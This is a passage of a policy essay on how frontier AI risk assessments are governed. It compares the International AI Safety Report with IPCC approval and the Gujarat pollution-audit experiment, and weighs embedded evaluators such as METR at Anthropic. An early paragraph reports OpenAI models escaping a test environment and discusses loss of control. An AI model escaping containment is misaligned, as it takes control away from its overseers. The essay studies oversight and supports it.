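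This procedure keeps ministers and developers from vetoing a sentence, but it gives the chair's views more weight. Bengio has warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's survival. He sits on the UK institute's advisory board and leads LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing its own goals. The report describes that approach as one of several promising research directions. It may deserve the mention, but readers should know about the connection. But the contributors also include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers known for their skepticism about predictions of AI catastrophe.

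The International AI Safety Report openly describes experts' disagreement about loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't easily regain it. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different assumptions about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. This breakdown is useful because evidence can bear on each assumption separately. The escape of OpenAI's models from a test environment in July 2026, for example, is evidence about abilities and behavior.

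However, the AI report doesn't show which contributors hold which view. It describes the competing positions and cites research for them, whereas the US intelligence estimate on Iraq named the agencies that dissented. A disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor or government. The conclusion claims "a high degree of convergence" on the report's core findings, one of which is that current ways of managing risk are "improving but insufficient". Someone worried about fraud and someone worried about extinction could both agree with that finding, which is much less specific than the chapters.

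The International AI Safety Report 2026 also covers less than the first edition, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. It says this choice followed wide consultation and complements a new United Nations panel with a broader remit. The UK institute had stopped covering bias a year earlier, but there is no public evidence that the government asked for the same change in the report.

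### The missing American signature

Thirty countries and international organizations, including Britain, China and the European Union, backed the 2026 edition, according to TIME (2026). The United States did not; Bengio said it had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether U.S. officials objected to the content or were simply withdrawing from another international project, as they had from the Paris climate agreement. The Commerce Department, which the 2025 edition had named, did not comment.

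TIME called the decision "largely symbolic", which was true as far as the text was concerned, because American researchers still wrote much of the report and American developers still reviewed it. But the panel's members are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, now has nobody in that role.

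### How governments approve climate summaries

The UK government said that bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, had inspired the AI report's principles. But the AI report leaves out the IPCC's most distinctive step, in which governments approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists write the full IPCC reports, which governments accept as a whole without line-by-line editing (IPCC, 2024).

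| | International AI Safety Report | IPCC summary |
|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Comment on a draft, then approve every line |
| Last word on the text | The chair | Governments by consensus, with scientists checking that changes fit the full report |
| Where disagreement appears | In the text, without contributors' names | Usually in the meeting's minutes, occasionally in a footnote |
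| What an objecting government can do | Decline to back the report | Hold up a sentence until others change or delete it |

The approval session usually lasts a week. De Pryck describes in *Governmental Approval* how delegates who object to a sentence meet its authors in a corridor or, if there are many of them, in a separate room. If they can't agree, the rules allow the summary to record the disagreement. But governments dislike being named there, and they sometimes agree to delete the passage instead. The scientists have some power too. When delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a 2014 summary, its authors threatened to resign, and the delegates became more cooperative.

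### What approval changes in the text

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries from two rounds of IPCC reports. All eight grew longer, by 17% to 53%, and politically sensitive passages changed in both directions.

| Passage in the 2013–2014 reports | Words in draft | Words in final text |
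|---|---|---|
| Total emissions compatible with climate targets | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |
| Synthesis report's box on the UN climate treaty's main goal | 156 | 0 |

The first passage stayed in despite serious opposition. *Changing climate change*, a study of the carbon budget idea, reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil objected to references to total emissions, and that delegates reportedly approved this part of the summary last. Governments cut more where the text touched on the responsibilities of particular countries. During negotiations for the Paris Agreement, one summary lost three figures and ten panels of other figures that showed emissions by region or income group.

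Mach and colleagues also classified all 886 changes to one summary. The summary's writers had made 598 of them before the approval session, mostly to improve clarity, rigor and explanation. The 288 changes made during the session more often concerned policy relevance, completeness and emphasis. This suggests that approval is partly ordinary editing.

The study probably understates the influence of governments, though. The authors made those earlier changes after reading governments' written comments, and De Pryck notes that they may censor themselves to avoid a government's red lines. Nobody can count the sentences they never wrote. Word counts also don't show whether a longer passage is clearer or just has more caveats. And one of the researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired the group that produced the summary. He called the approval process "a little jewel", according to Inside Climate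 News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*

Journalists judged the 2023 summary more harshly. Inside Climate News' *Corporate Interests ‘Watered Down’ the Latest IPCC Climate Report, Investigations Find* cites reports that delegates from countries producing fossil fuels and meat won changes that contradicted the evidence.

But scientists can slant a text as well. *The Politics of Approval* found that 60% of the authors who drafted recent summaries came from just 14 countries, with the United States, Germany and Britain supplying over a third. Approval lets developing countries challenge how researchers from richer ones describe the problem. The AI report's writers also come mostly from North American and European institutions, but a panel member from Kenya or Indonesia can only send comments if they think the writers have missed something.

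### What governments' consent is worth

De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons policymakers regard IPCC reports as legitimate. A government can't easily dismiss a sentence that its own delegates accepted, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court. But after approving a 2018 summary, the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Approval also doesn't ensure that politicians take in the findings. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* reports this problem in Britain, even though the British government takes part in every approval.

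If the International AI Safety Report had followed the IPCC's rules, the United States would have had to negotiate over the text or openly block it, both of which were harder than staying away. Without that negotiation, the report could state that safeguards were insufficient, but governments can ignore its findings without explaining why. It could also be updated faster, and two updates came out in the year between the first and second editions. Findings about AI can be out of date within months, and requiring a week-long session among nearly 200 governments would make such frequent updates much harder.

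The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for the United Nations panel in which a council could change the text or approve the final report by a two-thirds vote. This would prevent any single country from blocking a sentence, but it would let 20 members of a 30-member council rewrite one. The report's authors would then need the rule that protects IPCC scientists, which requires every change to fit the underlying evidence.

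## Changing who chooses and pays the assessor

A developer can usually choose which outsiders test its models, and a private auditor often depends on the company it audits for its fee. Reformers want to change one or both of these. AI audits are too new to provide much evidence on these reforms, but researchers have measured the effects of similar changes in other industries. The best study is a randomized experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

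### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

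In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one.

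| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at whatever price it could negotiate | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the readings | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which measured a random 20% again without warning |
| What accuracy earned | Nothing extra | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

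The colleges usually came within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit and measured the same pollutants at the same places. Late in the second year they also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could judge both groups of reports by the same standard.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% of readings exceeded it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, about 44% of the colleges' readings exceeded the limit, and auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant, so they hid roughly two-thirds of violations.

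The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. Some cheating continued, since auditors still reported a suspicious number of particle readings just under the limit.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned it than at its other plants. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This comparison is strong evidence about what the firms reported, but it gives a less precise estimate of how far their reports were from the colleges' readings, because fewer plants had both a report and a reading.

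Honest reports also led plants to pollute less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. A few very dirty plants also account for part of the average drop, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

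These auditors were often making up numbers, so the experiment is mainly evidence about deliberate misreporting. Moore and his colleagues, however, worried about auditors who sincerely lean toward their clients. An AI evaluator who gives a friendly developer the benefit of the doubt might respond less to a bonus, because they already believe the report is accurate. Random assignment could still help, since an evaluator who can't win the next contract by being agreeable has less reason to favor the developer.

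### Which parts of the package mattered

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the package separately, so they can't say how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the higher fee or the repeat measurements. They also doubted that some parts would work alone. With repeat measurements but no random assignment, an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency. With a higher fee but no checks, an auditor could keep the extra money or return it to the plant. If someone else assigned the auditor but the fee was too low to cover the laboratory work, the auditor would still have to guess the results.

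The bonus is a partial exception because it started a year later. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling through 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. Nothing similar happened under the old system. The researchers did not randomize the timing, though, so they can't rule out another cause. Auditors also reported more accurately on old-system plants once the colleges had visited one of them, which tentatively suggests that the checks mattered on their own.

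AI reformers can therefore draw only limited lessons from the Gujarat experiment. It did not test paying evaluators from a common fund while letting developers continue to choose them.

The repeat measurements would also need a different design for AI audits. An auditor in Gujarat who filed false reports on ten plants, each with a 20% chance of a check, had about an 89% chance of having at least one checked. At the same rate, an AI auditor who writes one report a year would face a 20% chance that year. Repeating a random fifth of the tests inside every audit would work better. This is possible for a jailbreak or a set of cyber tasks, but not for a judgment such as "catastrophic risk is low".

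The researchers estimated, very roughly, that the package cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They cautioned that the results cover only two years and that auditors might eventually collude with the people checking them.

### When borrowers began to pay for their ratings

A credit rating tells investors how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four years in between as a natural experiment. It compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, so changes in the economy or in the companies would affect both agencies' ratings.

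When only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging borrowers too, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. The increase averaged about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues calculated saved a borrower about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it could expect a high fee or where the borrower had more at stake because its credit was weaker. This pattern is the best evidence that the fee caused the increase.

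But higher ratings are not always less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults, and predicted them sooner, after they began charging borrowers. This may be because borrowers share more information with agencies they hire. If so, S&P may have raised some ratings because it had learned favorable information about the borrowers.

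Charging investors for ratings does not guarantee neutrality either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that paying investors are likely to bias ratings toward what they want to hear, although scrutiny from a rated company's more sophisticated investors can counteract this.

AI developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, so it matters whether an evaluator's access to information depends on being paid by the developer. An evaluator who takes no money from a developer but sees only its public product may be less useful than a paid one with access to its records. An evaluator can have access without taking the developer's money if a law or contract guarantees that access and someone else pays the fee.

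### Audits of whole companies

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed plan for AI in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside experts with secure access to confidential information to verify developers' safety claims and judge their practices against agreed standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would also cover models that companies use only internally, which a test before public release can miss.

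The plan grades audits on four assurance levels, according to how much a reader can rely on them. The lowest level matches the best current practice and is meant for frontier developers in general. Brundage and colleagues recommend the next level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. In Gujarat the colleges could expose a false reading by taking a second sample, but an AI auditor would also have to establish, for example, that the model under test is the one the company uses.

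As in the earlier cases, readers of a joint assessment often can't tell whether "we found no serious risk" is based on a month of work inside the company or a week of using a chat window. Publishing these levels would at least show them the difference.

The plan is less specific about independence. It calls for disclosure of financial ties and for standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. A nonprofit overseer with government-approved standards could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But Brundage and colleagues say only that other ways of paying auditors "should also be urgently explored", although this is the question on which the Gujarat evidence is most informative. American financial auditing has had an overseer of this kind since 2002, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

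Several of the plan's many authors work for organizations that test AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Such groups would get work from a demand for audits. Their experience also makes the plan realistic about access. They report that developers now negotiate each evaluation separately and can strongly influence its timing, scope and what the evaluator publishes.

### Limits on moving between companies and auditors

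The plan also includes cooling-off periods, during which people who leave a developer may not audit it and people who leave an auditor may not join a developer they have assessed. The second restriction is probably more important, because an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to assess it leniently, and no financial disclosure will show this.

A two-year cooling-off period would reduce the supply of evaluators, since so many come from developers and their knowledge may be out of date by the time it ends. Many also hold shares from their old jobs. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate, which is sensible, but someone with shares in a competitor could also profit from a harsh report. A ban on owning shares in any AI company would address both conflicts but exclude even more qualified people.

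An official can also use such ties as a pretext for removing someone, which is one possible explanation for Collin Burns's brief appointment at CAISI. A fixed waiting period for everyone is harder to misuse in this way than a decision about one person.

### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei's proposal focuses on access. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and he immediately committed Anthropic to the idea. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law, including one on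 testing and auditing and another on embedded evaluators.

A METR team was working inside Anthropic by October 15, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team had six people and could publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can make METR remove some sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

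In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that this could not work because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and the two organizations are socially too close. On the last point, he quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. The bank comparison is weak for the same reasons, since a bank can't choose its supervisors or make them leave.

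METR's first results, published on November 5, partly answer him. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

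Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the confidential version of the same document, Anthropic was less certain and called it plausible that the overall speed-up was above 2. METR could compare the two versions only because it had inside access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but said that Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold. In this field, assessors rarely dissent from a developer's risk assessment on the record and under their own name.

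The disagreement was also fairly comfortable for Anthropic, because METR's estimate supports Amodei's call for a slowdown. A report issued a week before a launch saying that Claude's safeguards were failing would be a harder test.

The public also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster, which is a legitimate commercial reason and arguably a safety reason too. Under their agreement, METR could reveal that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's conclusions depended on the missing evidence, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. This removes the ambiguity that Dye described, because readers know that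 the evidence exists and that someone outside the company has seen it, but they still have to trust METR about what the evidence means.

The Gujarat package changed both who chose the assessor and who paid it. Under this arrangement, METR does not depend on Anthropic for its income, but Anthropic still chose METR and can decline to invite it back. So the early results are encouraging about an unpaid evaluator with good access, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a developer can't choose its evaluator.

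### Disclosure as a cheaper remedy

AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside AI evaluations, relies on disclosure. A developer can still choose and pay its evaluator, but readers learn about the arrangement and can take it into account. Disclosure would have helped in the FrontierMath case, where readers did not know that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

However, disclosure does not make the evaluator's report more informative. In the models of biased advice, the adviser can credibly give only broad grades even though everyone knows the bias. In Gujarat, everyone also knew about the conflict of interest. Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable. The regulator hardly reviewed them, and the false reports continued until the incentives changed.

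### What each proposal would fix

| Proposal | Failure modes it mainly addresses | What it leaves | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat tests | Control through staffing; disputes over counting, where a test is repeatable | Narrow scope; wording; selective release; use in another fight | Tested on pollution audits |
| Company-wide audits with assurance levels | Narrow scope; disputes over counting; part of control through access | Wording; selective release, since the public may get only a summary; use in another fight | Proposal, though some current evaluations reach the lowest level |
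| Cooling-off periods | Control through staffing | The other five | Part of the same proposal |
| AEF-1 | Part of selective release | The other five, including who chooses the evaluator | Voluntary standard |
| Embedded evaluators | Control through access; wording that hides disagreement | Selective release, in part; control through staffing, while the developer picks the team; use in another fight | Practice at Anthropic; proposed as law |

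None of these changes would stop officials or companies from using an assessment in a different conflict. An independent audit of Claude would not have prevented the Pentagon from labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk during a contract dispute, but it might have made the label harder to defend, because a court could have compared the Pentagon's memo with the auditor's findings.

### Who should choose instead

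If developers don't choose their auditors, the obvious alternative is for the government to do it. In Gujarat, the researchers ran the lottery that assigned auditors, and the regulator wanted accurate reports. The US government is less neutral about AI. It buys the models, promotes their export and has fought one developer in court. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Officials who have told the public to be optimistic about AI may be reluctant to assign the strictest auditor.

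A lottery would limit this influence, because neither officials nor companies could pick the auditor for a particular model. They would then compete to influence which auditors are on the list the lottery draws from. An accrediting body whose members come from several places, including Congress and the insurance industry, would be harder for one side to capture than an office inside the Commerce Department. Funding would be easy by comparison. If six developers each contributed $5 million a year, the pool would be three times CAISI's budget.

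The supply of auditors is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and their work was fairly routine. Only a handful of groups can assess a frontier model in depth, and they specialize, so a pure lottery might assign biologists to a cyber risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organizations form teams to fill gaps in expertise. Frequent rotation would also waste time, since an auditor has to learn how each developer works. Duflo and colleagues made the same point about financial auditors and suggested assignments of more than a year.

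Classified tests would need a separate arrangement, because an outside auditor can't repeat the NSA's secret benchmark without a security clearance, and the NSA would have to agree to any check of its work. The Energy Department's laboratories have cleared staff and relevant knowledge, so they could repeat a sample of the tests. They are part of the same government, but they don't depend on the NSA for their budget.

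The last difficulty is that an honest report doesn't by itself make a developer fix the problem. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity, and had done so to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. An American developer that receives a bad audit faces no comparable rule. It may still fix the problem to protect its reputation, or because it fears an order like the one against Fable 5, but neither pressure depends reliably on what the auditor found.

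### What is law and what is practice

Most of this was still voluntary in December 2026. The White House accord commits its signatories to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to hire any.

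Amodei outlined a bill that would require rivals to accept embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already had, and David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Some of its details count against that reading. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he says that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him on both points, though he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. If a clean audit protected a developer in court, it would be worth much more to the developer, who would then have a stronger reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

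Under the accord, the six companies are due to hire their auditors by December 31, and each will choose its own. They could run a small version of the Gujarat experiment without waiting for Congress. The companies would agree on a list of qualified auditors, pay them from a common fund and assign them by lot, and a second auditor would repeat a random fifth of the tests. Six companies are too few for firm statistics, but a large gap between the two auditors' findings would be easy to see.
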